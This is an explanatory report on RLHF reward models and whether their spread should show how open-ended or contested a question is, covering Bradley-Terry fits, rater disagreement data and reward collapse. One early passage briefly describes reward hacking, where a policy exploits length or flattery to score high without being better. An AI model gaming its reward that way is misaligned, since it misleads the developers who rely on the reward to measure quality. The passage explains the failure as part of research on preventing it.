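# Should a Learned Reward Show How Open-Ended or Contested a Question Is?

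## How rewards are learned, and four meanings of their spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People cannot read every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Each score is a single number that rates one answer. It is less clear what the scores for a set of answers should show about the question.

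Take two prompts that Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, set against each other: "what is the capital of New Zealand" and "write a short story about your best friend". Song and colleagues think that the rewards for the two should look different. An answer about the capital is right or wrong, so its reward should be either high or low. Stories can be poor, passable or excellent, so their rewards should fill a continuous range. On this view, somebody who saw only the scores could tell the factual question from the creative one. (Their main finding is that training on rankings can instead push every prompt's rewards towards one common pattern, which they call reward collapse.)

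The proposal is plausible, but so is its opposite. If a hundred stories about a friend are all good, there is no obvious reason for their rewards to lie far apart. A prompt is open-ended if it admits several good responses that differ in substance, and contested if informed people disagree about which responses are good. The friend story is mostly open-ended, while "what is the best cuisine in the world", which Song and colleagues also count as open-ended, seems mostly contested. Whether the spread of a reward should show either property depends on what "spread" means, and people who work on reward models use the idea for at least four different quantities. To tell them apart, one has to know where a reward comes from.

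### From comparisons to a trained policy

A person gives a language model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. The model is called the policy, π, when it is treated as this probability distribution over responses.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual training in three steps. Developers begin by fine-tuning a general language model on examples of good answers. That model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one response that recommends coffee and another that recommends tea. From a large collection of such choices the developers fit a reward model r(x, y), usually itself a language model that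 outputs a number. In the last step they train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as the reference model π_ref, from which this last step starts. The weight β sets the price of moving away.

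The penalty exists because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual failure, reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score high without being better, for instance because they are longer or flatter the user. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy near its starting point. It also makes the policy that training aims for depend on the reference model as well as the reward.

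Developers still do it this way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical tutorial, presents the same sequence of reward learning followed by policy learning under a KL penalty. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, keeps a stage of training against a learned reward for what it calls open-ended quality, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Its developers collected no new human labels and instead scored their policy's responses with an existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. In such a case, any trace of open-endedness or disagreement in the scores has to come from other people's data and choice of fitting procedure.

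### A reward gap is a log-odds

The usual fitting procedure rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the rewards are equal, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards one as A's lead grows. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log P(winner over loser) over the collected choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

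Solving the formula for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) ),

the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. If 70 people in 100 prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A split of 51 to 49, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example, gives 0.04, and a split of 99 to 1 gives about 4.6. For a unanimous preference no finite gap is large enough, and only limits on the model or on the length of training keep the number from growing.

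So a reward gap measures how reliably people choose A over B, not how much better A is. If every reader finds one story very slightly better than another, the ideal gap is enormous. If half the readers love the first story and detest the second, and the other half feel the reverse, the ideal gap is zero. Song and colleagues make a related complaint that any ranking of responses leaves out the size of the differences between them.

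The log-odds reading also describes an ideal fit, and in practice training loses some of the information about disagreement that such a fit needs. A single comparison records only a winner and a loser, so the loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same hard label, as Hahami and colleagues point out. A reward model can recover the 51% only if its training data include many judgments of that pair, or many similar pairs judged in different directions. When several people judge one pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A pair that split 70 to 30 then enters training the same way as a unanimous one.

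*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the formula also assumes each response has one fixed utility, and that annotators depart from it only through random biases that follow a particular probability distribution. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, each person chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time, while in another, 70 people always choose coffee and 30 always choose tea. Most of us would call only the second group divided, but a Bradley-Terry reward model fits both with the same gap of 0.85 between the rewards for coffee and tea.

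Adding the same constant c to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference, because the gap (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) still equals r_A − r_B. The fit to the data is therefore unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write it as C(x) and call the model underdetermined, because the comparisons cannot distinguish any reward model from a whole family of others. Only differences between rewards can therefore be read as log-odds, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, so a reward of 3 for one story about a friend has no meaning by itself.

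Adding a constant c to the reward for every response to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged, at least in idealized policy training, because it raises every policy's expected reward by c. GRPO, a training method, scores several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average from each score, which cancels the constant.

### Four quantities that people call spread

Response spread is how much a reward varies across different responses to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, who study it because a policy learns slowly when it is low, define it as the variance of the reward over responses drawn from the policy:

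response spread(x) = Var over y ~ π of r(x, y) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

with y and y′ two independent draws. The right-hand form shows that response spread is about gaps, so the free constant has no effect on it. The scale of the reward does: doubling every score quadruples the variance, and for this reason Razin and colleagues normalise rewards before comparing one reward model with another. The policy matters too. A reward model that separates good stories from bad ones will have almost no response spread for a policy that writes only good ones. This is the quantity that Song and colleagues have in mind, more or less, though they care about the shape of the distribution (two clumps or an even range) and a variance is a crude summary of shape.

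Rater spread is how much people's judgements of one and the same response vary. If M people give a response the ratings s_1 to s_M, with mean s̄, then

rater spread(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ (s_m − s̄)².

Measuring rater spread requires several ratings of the same response, which many datasets lack. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements for two datasets that have them. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, so disagreement there concerns a pair rather than a single response. Excluding pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The public version of HelpSteer2 omits the samples with high disagreement, so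 a reward model trained on it learns from data with less rater spread than the raters produced. Xiao and colleagues cite similar rates of disagreement, 37% and 23%, from two earlier projects with trained labellers.

Rater spread is an imperfect measure of contestedness. Suppose four raters give one response 5, 4, 3 and 2, and give another 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order. Each response has a rater spread of 1.25, but every rater scores the first response one point higher, so a comparison between the two would be unanimous. The raters differ in how strictly they use the scale.

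Model uncertainty is how much the predicted reward would change if developers trained the reward model again or on more data. An ordinary reward model outputs one number and, as Hahami and colleagues note, offers no estimate of this. The common remedy is an ensemble: train K reward models that differ in random seed or in data sample, and take the standard deviation of their scores. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this uncertainty,

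u(x, y) = √( (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² ),

where r_k is the k-th model's reward and r̄ the average over the K models.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to one prompt and response. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. On data like the training data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged on other data. On both a summarisation and a dialogue task, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Estimates of the size of such disagreement are rough because ensembles are small. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of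 a variance estimated from five models at about 71%.

Model uncertainty and rater spread are different quantities, though both can look like disagreement about the score. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition, which splits the total variance of a preference label into two terms. The first is model uncertainty, the variance in the expected label across plausible reward models, and it shrinks with more data. The second is the average variance within each model, which remains however much data is collected. For example, if people split 70 to 30 over coffee and tea, the label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 no matter how many of them a company asks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty with an ensemble of networks and rater spread with several human annotations of the same item, but it treats both as signs that the reward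 may be wrong. That treatment suits model uncertainty better, because a large rater spread may accurately reflect a divided public.

The free constant can inflate u in an ensemble. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, and a retrained copy scores them 12 and 11. Both models give the same difference between the scores, which is all that comparisons can teach them, yet u is about 7. Eisenstein and colleagues, and later *RewardUQ*, remove most of this artefact by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero.

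Lastly there is the prompt-level score, the average reward of the responses to one prompt,

prompt-level score(x) = E over y ~ π of r(x, y),

and the spread in question is the variation of this average from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within a prompt leave it free, since it moves one for one with C(x). A reward model that learns from ratings instead is not free in this way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that a loss which penalises the distance between score and rating pulls each prompt's average towards the average human rating.

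In practice, the constant in pairwise reward models varies from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six public reward models on HelpSteer2, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, and found that between 0.34 and 0.64 of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than within them. For human ratings of the same responses, the share was about zero. *Rufus-Air* reports a similar pattern from its search for training prompts. In one public dataset, which also had by far the longest responses, its reward model gave high scores to both sides of each pair.

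Some of this variation carries information about which prompts have well-rated responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score an estimate of its prompt's average, then kept the top 30% of a pool of responses drawn from many prompts. For all six models, the subtraction made the kept responses less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They used the original HelpSteer, where human ratings do differ from prompt to prompt. The experiment did not test whether the variation is related to how open-ended or contested the prompts are.

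### A worked example

Suppose that four people rate three responses to each of three prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the policy gives each response with probability one third. The responses to the New Zealand prompt are "Wellington", "Auckland" and "Sydney". The contested prompt asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the responses are a firm yes, a firm no and a survey of both positions. The responses to the story prompt are three quite different stories, all good.

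| Prompt | Ratings of the three responses | Mean ratings | Response spread | Average rater spread | Prompt-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of New Zealand | 5,5,5,5 / 1,1,1,1 / 1,1,1,1 | 5, 1, 1 | 3.56 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | 5,5,1,1 / 1,1,5,5 / 3,3,3,3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Story about a friend | 4,4,4,4 / 4,4,4,4 / 4,4,4,4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here the reward of a response is its mean rating. The capital question has a large response spread and no rater spread, because the answers differ in quality and the raters agree on how good each one is. The question about meat has a response spread of zero, because its answers all have the same mean rating. Its average rater spread is 2.67, because the two firm answers each have a rater spread of 4, the largest possible for four ratings on this scale, and the survey has none.

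The two columns add up to something. Pool the twelve ratings for a prompt and take their variance, and the result is the response spread plus the average rater spread: 3.56 + 0 for the capital and 0 + 2.67 for meat. A reward model that predicts the mean rating keeps the response spread and throws the rater spread away. That is why the question about meat and the request for a story look alike to it, flat in both cases, although one divides people down the middle and the other pleases them all. (The prompt-level scores do differ, 3 against 4, but three mediocre stories would also have averaged 3.)

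Comparisons would not help. On the question about meat, the raters split two against two on each of the three pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. It also gives the stories equal rewards, because the raters have no preference and pick at random. For the capital, all four raters prefer "Wellington" to each of the other two responses, so the gap between its reward and theirs grows without limit.

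The capital question's response spread in the table also depends on the policy. If the policy learns to answer "Wellington" 98 times in 100, the variance falls to 16 × 0.98 × 0.02, about 0.31, which is less than a tenth of what it was, even though the question, the raters and the reward model haven't changed. Anyone using response spread to infer a question's type would therefore have to specify the policy.

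Model uncertainty has no column because ratings alone do not determine it. If the training data included many similar disputes, three retrained reward models might score the firm yes about meat at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, a standard deviation of 0.1. The models would agree closely on the average rating even though the raters' own scores had a standard deviation of 2. On an obscure point of tax law with a single right answer, the same three models might give 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 to a response that every expert would rate 5. That uncertainty comes from a gap in the training data and does not indicate whether the question is contested.

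Whether the spread should carry this information is therefore several questions, and their answers can differ. For response spread, the question is whether good stories should receive unequal rewards. The policy trains on those gaps, so the answer affects what it will write. For rater spread, the question is whether a reward model should record that people are split over meat, which it cannot do with only one mean per response. Model uncertainty is a poor place for the information because it should vanish as data accumulates, even when a real disagreement remains. A developer could raise or lower the prompt-level score, C(x), to mark every contested prompt without changing any comparison between responses to the same prompt, and a policy trained to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective would be exactly the same.

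## What makes a question open-ended or contested

"Name a prime number below 20" is open-ended because it has eight right answers. Anyone who knows what a prime is accepts all eight, so it isn't contested. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is contested because people who have thought hard about it reject one another's answers, but it has too few possible answers to be open-ended. The two properties are easy to confuse because both questions have several answers with supporters.

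To keep the two properties apart, imagine that each informed person writes a list, G, of the responses to a prompt that they consider good, counting responses that differ only in wording as one. A prompt is open-ended to the extent that the individual lists are long. It is contested to the extent that the lists differ from person to person. For two people, a simple measure of agreement is

overlap = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|,

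the number of responses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists have an overlap of 1, and lists with nothing in common have an overlap of 0.

For the capital of New Zealand, every list contains only "Wellington", so the lists are short and the overlap is 1. For the prime number, every list has the same eight entries, so the overlap is also 1. On meat, one person's list may contain only "yes" and another's only "no". These lists are as short as those for the capital, but their overlap is 0. For a poem about the sea, the lists are long and partly agree. If one reader admires poems 1 to 6 out of ten and another admires poems 4 to 9, they share three of the nine poems that at least one of them admires, an overlap of one third.

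Pooling the lists hides all this. Suppose three answers to a question each have supporters. Everybody might accept all three, or three factions might each accept one and reject the others. The pooled list has three entries either way, so somebody who counted only "answers that people consider good" would call the question open-ended in both cases.

There is decent evidence that well-informed people still disagree about eating meat. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 philosophical questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both is permissible, and 26% towards the view that eating animal products is permissible but eating animals is not. Not all of these philosophers work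 on ethics, but nearly all are probably familiar with the arguments.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that readers agreed little when they compared creative writing by reasoning models with that of models that do not reason at length. One annotator favoured the reasoning models 70 to 80% of the time on most aspects of the writing, while another preferred them overall in only 37% of cases. The average of five readers' judgements had a reliability of about 0.27, where 1 means no noise, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study. The researchers attributed the disagreement to taste, because the differences in quality were so subtle. That seems right, but the same readers would presumably have agreed about a good story and a page of gibberish, so how contested a creative prompt looks depends partly on which responses people compare.

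### When two answers count as different

The length of a list of answers depends on what counts as a separate answer. Two poems with different words and the same image might count as one answer or two. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the concept of functional diversity. Two responses are functionally diverse when a user would see them as meaningfully different for the task. Because what makes a difference meaningful varies with the task, the paper sorts tasks into eight categories.

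| Category | Example | What makes two responses different |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified, one correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing should |
| Underspecified, many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice | The option picked |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
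| Problem or design with partly checkable solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | The method |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and the like |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view taken |

To check the scheme, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were the same or different. Half of them saw the criterion for the relevant category, and the other half had only the general idea of a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90. Individual annotators matched one another 99% of the time on the two kinds of factual question in the first two rows, but only 74% of the time on creative writing. So people differ somewhat even over how many different poems they are looking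 at. (The study left out mathematical problems, because the annotators lacked the training to compare methods.)

When Jain and colleagues used general-purpose techniques to make a model's answers more varied, the model gave about two different answers on average across five attempts at questions with a single correct answer, so at least one had to be wrong. Benchmarks that contain only open-ended prompts, such as Infinity-Chat, cannot detect these errors.

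The eight categories classify questions by how open-ended they are, but not by how contested they are. "What is a good Mother's Day gift?" and "is it wrong to eat meat?" both ask for advice or opinions, and both allow different views. Most people would accept both flowers and a book as good answers to the first question, but far fewer would accept both yes and no as good answers to the second.

### Splits that have other causes

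The table's example of a well-specified question, about the largest Spanish-speaking country, is underspecified, in the sense that it omits something the asker has in mind that the right answer depends on. (Jain and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any factual question with many correct answers, and they caution that their labels are not precise definitions.) The answer is Mexico by population and Argentina by area, so two raters who disagree may agree on every fact and differ only in how they read "largest". Adding "by population" would settle the matter. No such phrase would settle the question about meat, and somebody who asks for a prime below 20 has left nothing out, because any of the eight is a correct answer.

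More context doesn't always remove splits of this sort. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the effect of context on natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads one text and judges how likely a second one is to be true. Their raters judged the same substitution, such as "picnicking" for "boating", with only the two words shown, with a sentence around each, or with a whole paragraph before the second sentence. The variance of the judgements rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. A paragraph of background also differs from a statement of what the asker wants, because it gives raters more to interpret, and they may interpret it differently.

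Their main experiment is more useful for the definitions because it measures the shape of disagreement as well as its size. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the rest. If the raters were all aiming at one true answer and missing it at random, the mixture should have had no advantage. In 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second group of substantial size. A wide spread around a single peak, by contrast, may only mean that the pair is hard to judge.

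The shape of the ratings is only a clue to whether a question is open-ended or contested. A hard question with one right answer can also produce two peaks if a wrong answer is tempting enough, as when some people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed about inferences because some failed to imagine a scenario in which the obvious conclusion would be false. Typically only one label was correct, so the researchers saw no point in preserving the disagreement as information.

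Raters also make mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to find them. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their explanation. This test marked 129 of 878 labels as errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the variation was not error. However, the items came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

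One item shows how strict the test is. The text said a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for inserts, and the annotators had to decide whether this fitted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked a contradiction and later rejected that reasoning, but two of the other three found it sensible.

Most datasets have no second round, so researchers count dissenters instead. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied divided items, some from HelpSteer2, only where at least two annotators disagreed with the majority. This rule helps exclude disagreement caused by mistakes. If each of four raters independently makes a mistake 5% of the time on an easy item, at least one will do so on about 19% of such items, but two or more will on only 1.4%. The rule also discards real minority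 views, because a view held by one person in ten will seldom have two supporters on a panel of five.

Forced choices create another kind of split. People asked whether 7 or 13 is the better answer to the prime number question may divide evenly because they don't care which is chosen. They all accept the same answers, but their votes look like those on a contested question. Allowing ties, as MultiPref does, removes much of this problem.

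These disagreements have different remedies. Clarification from the asker resolves an underspecified request, rechecking the answer catches a mistake, and a good explanation helps with a hard problem. If people still reject one another's answers after these steps, the question is contested in the sense used in this report.

### Why some disagreement lasts

Linguists and philosophers studied lasting disagreement long before reward models existed. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that machine learning has wrongly treated this disagreement as noise. Plank uses "human label variation" for the differences that remain when annotators are doing their best, and reserves "error" for such things as lapses of attention. Plank chose "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, when sometimes they can be.

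That clarifies what counts as error, but Plank's term covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disputes and cases where several options are correct, so it applies to both the question about primes and the one about meat. Designing a reward requires separate names for these two kinds of question, because a firm answer about meat loses some people's approval, while a good answer about primes loses nobody's.

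The word "contested" takes much of its meaning from *Essentially Contested Concepts*, in which Gallie (1956) asks why people argue endlessly about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. All admire the same great team of the past, and each believes its own style truly continues that team's. No general principle can rank the styles, but the supporters have real arguments and sometimes convert one another.

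On Gallie's account, a concept of this kind expresses approval of an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and it can develop in ways nobody can predict. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word and partly understands their criteria. Democracy, for example, might mean above all that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of office, or that citizens take part in politics continuously. Somebody can know everything about a country's institutions and still have to decide how to weigh these three features.

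Gallie therefore explains why informed people might never agree, which a count of dissenting raters cannot do. The paper also considers the objection that the bowling teams may be playing different games, in which case using different names would end the quarrel. This resembles the problem of underspecified requests. Gallie replies that the teams share an exemplar, the admired team whose achievement they are all trying to continue. Without something shared, the dispute is a confusion between two concepts. The same check works on prompts. If two raters would stop arguing once each had explained what they took the question to mean, the question was ambiguous rather than contested.

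Gallie's account fits the four cases unevenly. The question of what makes a good poem is close to his own example of art. The meat question fits less clearly, because people may share a concept of wrongness but differ over how much an animal's suffering counts, and because Gallie treats the central concepts of ethics as a separate problem. So contested questions are a broader class than questions about essentially contested concepts. Experts disagree on contested questions too, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that their disagreement should be studied, not merely cleaned out of the data.

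### What divides the raters of chatbot answers

The best evidence on why people disagree about language models' responses comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose two datasets the previous section described. The disagreement rates given there, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, include pairs with a single dissenter. Counting only pairs where each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better, the rates were 11% and 15%.

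The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
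| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance. With partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable for a task like this, but the labels for any one pair are still open to dispute. The samples are also small. A share of 20% in 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the order of the middle rows means little.

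Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the splits reflect individual preferences and not mistakes by annotators. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its "errors" are faults in a response, such as a false statement, which some raters miss or forgive, and it has no category for a rater's own slip. Two long answers usually differ in length or layout, so a researcher who looks for a sensible reason behind a split will nearly always find one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round is a stronger test because it goes back to the people who gave the labels, but nobody has applied it to these pairs. Still, splits over length and format are so frequent that it is hard to believe slips explain most of them.

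Little of the table concerns the questions themselves. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for the difference between the hot pots of two Chinese cities, Chongqing and Chengdu. This request for information isn't obviously divisive, but people disagreed about whether the answer should be a numbered list or a set of headed sections. Another prompt, from MultiPref, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The researchers attributed the raters' disagreement to the difference in length between the two responses (356 words and 53 words), though the question itself could well have divided them.

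The reverse can also happen, at least in principle. In the previous section's worked example, the survey of both positions on meat drew no disagreement, and a good enough survey might please everyone. People on opposite sides can share an entry on their lists that takes neither side. But some people find balance evasive, especially when they think one side is plainly wrong. In MultiPref, raters often split over two responses that both declined the request, for example when one criticised the request's premise more openly.

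Both questions and responses can be contested. A question is contested if people divide over the position a response takes, and would stay on the same sides if every response were equally long and equally well written. A response is contested if people disagree about how good it is for any reason, including its formatting. Rater spread measures only how contested responses are. To isolate how contested a question is, a researcher would have to vary the position while holding style fixed, then vary the style while holding position fixed. The pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't allow this, because their responses differ in style, position and other ways at once.

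The results also depend on the raters and the prompts. MultiPref's 189 annotators were fluent English speakers recruited online, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 all lived in the United States. Either group could agree on a question that people in different countries answer differently. The prompts matter as much as the raters. MultiPref includes prompts written to elicit harmful answers, and a large share of its disagreements are about safety or competing refusals, while none in the HelpSteer2 sample are.

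Language models may not get around the limits of a rater pool, because their disagreement helps to find divided items but doesn't identify the reason for the division. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human annotators, and that small changes in the prompt also sway most of the models more on those texts. The researchers infer that the texts, or the instructions for labelling them, are ambiguous. That may be so, but models learn from what people write, so they could equally have picked up both sides of a real dispute.

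### A settled fact that many people reject

Judged only by how much raters disagree, the question of whether childhood vaccines cause autism is as contested as the one about meat. The evidence that vaccines do not cause autism is overwhelming, but a sizeable part of the public believes they do, so a large and varied panel would split over a response that gives the correct answer. Raters would still disagree after a second look, and neither length nor ambiguity would explain the disagreement.

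Philosophers of education have debated how teachers should decide which issues to present as open. Disagreement alone is an absurd test, since a handful of deniers could make any historical fact controversial. In 2008, Michael Hand proposed an "epistemic criterion". Roughly, an issue is controversial only if more than one view of it is compatible with reason, and otherwise a teacher should teach the known answer as true. Tillson's *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) defends the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. Hand's later essay *Revisited* surveys the objections and answers one of them at length. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, a scholar named Robertson distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public.

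The definition of "contested" used here is in line with Hand's view because it refers to informed people. If "informed" meant "accepts the expert view", no question on which experts have a view could be contested, and the definition would be circular. It has to mean something like "knows the evidence and the main arguments". Even this doesn't settle every case, because some people who reject vaccines have read a great deal, and somebody has to judge whether their reasons are any good.

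For facts, there are usually shared standards for making that judgement. Gallie contrasts contested concepts with scientific theories, most of which are eventually decisively defeated, judged by standards that their rivals share. The claim that vaccines cause autism has been defeated in this way. The argument about meat has not been settled, and it is hard to say what would settle it. Many real prompts mix the two kinds of question. A single answer may have to deal with both the settled question of whether vaccines cause autism and the unsettled one of whether the state should compel parents to vaccinate.

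Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve of a response that denies the link between vaccines and autism, and 60 of 100 approve of one that defends eating meat. Both sets of votes have the same variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and would give a reward model trained only on them no basis for treating the two questions differently. To distinguish the questions, its developers would need to judge the evidence or get ratings from people who know it.

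## The case for evenly spread rewards on open-ended prompts

The idea that a reward should show what kind of question was asked dates from 2023, when Song and colleagues presented a paper on reward collapse at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They prove that training on rankings for long enough gives every prompt the same set of scores. Such training therefore cannot give only high or low scores on closed prompts, which have a single right answer, and also a continuous range of scores on open-ended ones. They conclude that developers should change the training loss.

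The proof is sound and short enough to follow, but its assumptions don't match current practice well. The two ideal shapes are supported by a few examples rather than an argument.

### How the prompt drops out

Suppose that people rank n responses to a prompt from best to worst, without ties. Write r₁ for the reward of the best response and rₙ for the reward of the worst. Training looks for the rewards that maximise

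Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ),

summed over every pair in which response i ranks above response j. U is an increasing function, so a larger lead for the better response always counts for more. With U(x) = −log(1 + exp(−x)), this is the Bradley-Terry fit described earlier.

Song and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the network is flexible enough to give each training response whatever reward makes the sum largest. The rewards for one prompt then place no limit on the rewards for another, so training reduces to choosing, separately for each prompt, n numbers between 0 and 1 that maximise the sum. This problem depends only on n and U, not on the wording of the prompt or the responses. If U is strictly concave (its slope falls as the lead grows), the problem has exactly one solution, so eight ranked answers about New Zealand and eight ranked stories get the same eight rewards.

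Four responses are enough to see the patterns. They make six pairs, and with U(x) = x the sum is

3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄,

because the best response wins three comparisons, the next wins two and loses one, and so on. The sum is largest when r₁ and r₂ are 1 and r₃ and r₄ are 0. With U(x) = log x, the top reward is again 1 and the bottom one 0. By symmetry the middle two are b and 1 − b, which leaves

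2 log b + 2 log(1 − b) + log(2b − 1)

to maximise. Setting the derivative to zero gives 5b² − 5b + 1 = 0, so b is about 0.72. The same steps with U(x) = −1/x give about 0.68.

| U(x) | Rewards of four responses | Pattern with very many responses |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half the rewards at 1, half at 0 |
| log x | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | The whole range, crowded towards both ends |
| −1/x | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | The whole range, evenly |

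The last two rows hardly differ with four responses, but with very many responses, about 41% of the rewards under log x lie within 0.1 of either end of the range, compared with 20% under −1/x.

The rows differ in the slope of U for small leads. Under U(x) = x, an extra 0.1 of lead adds the same amount to the sum whether two responses are nearly tied or far apart, so ties at the top and bottom carry no extra penalty. Under −1/x, the sum falls toward negative infinity as any two rewards approach each other, so the best solution keeps all of them apart.

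### A loss for each kind of prompt

If U fixes the shape of the reward distribution, developers can change that shape by using different functions for different prompts. They can use x where they want rewards to be either high or low, and −1/x where they want them spread evenly. Song and colleagues call this a prompt-aware loss.

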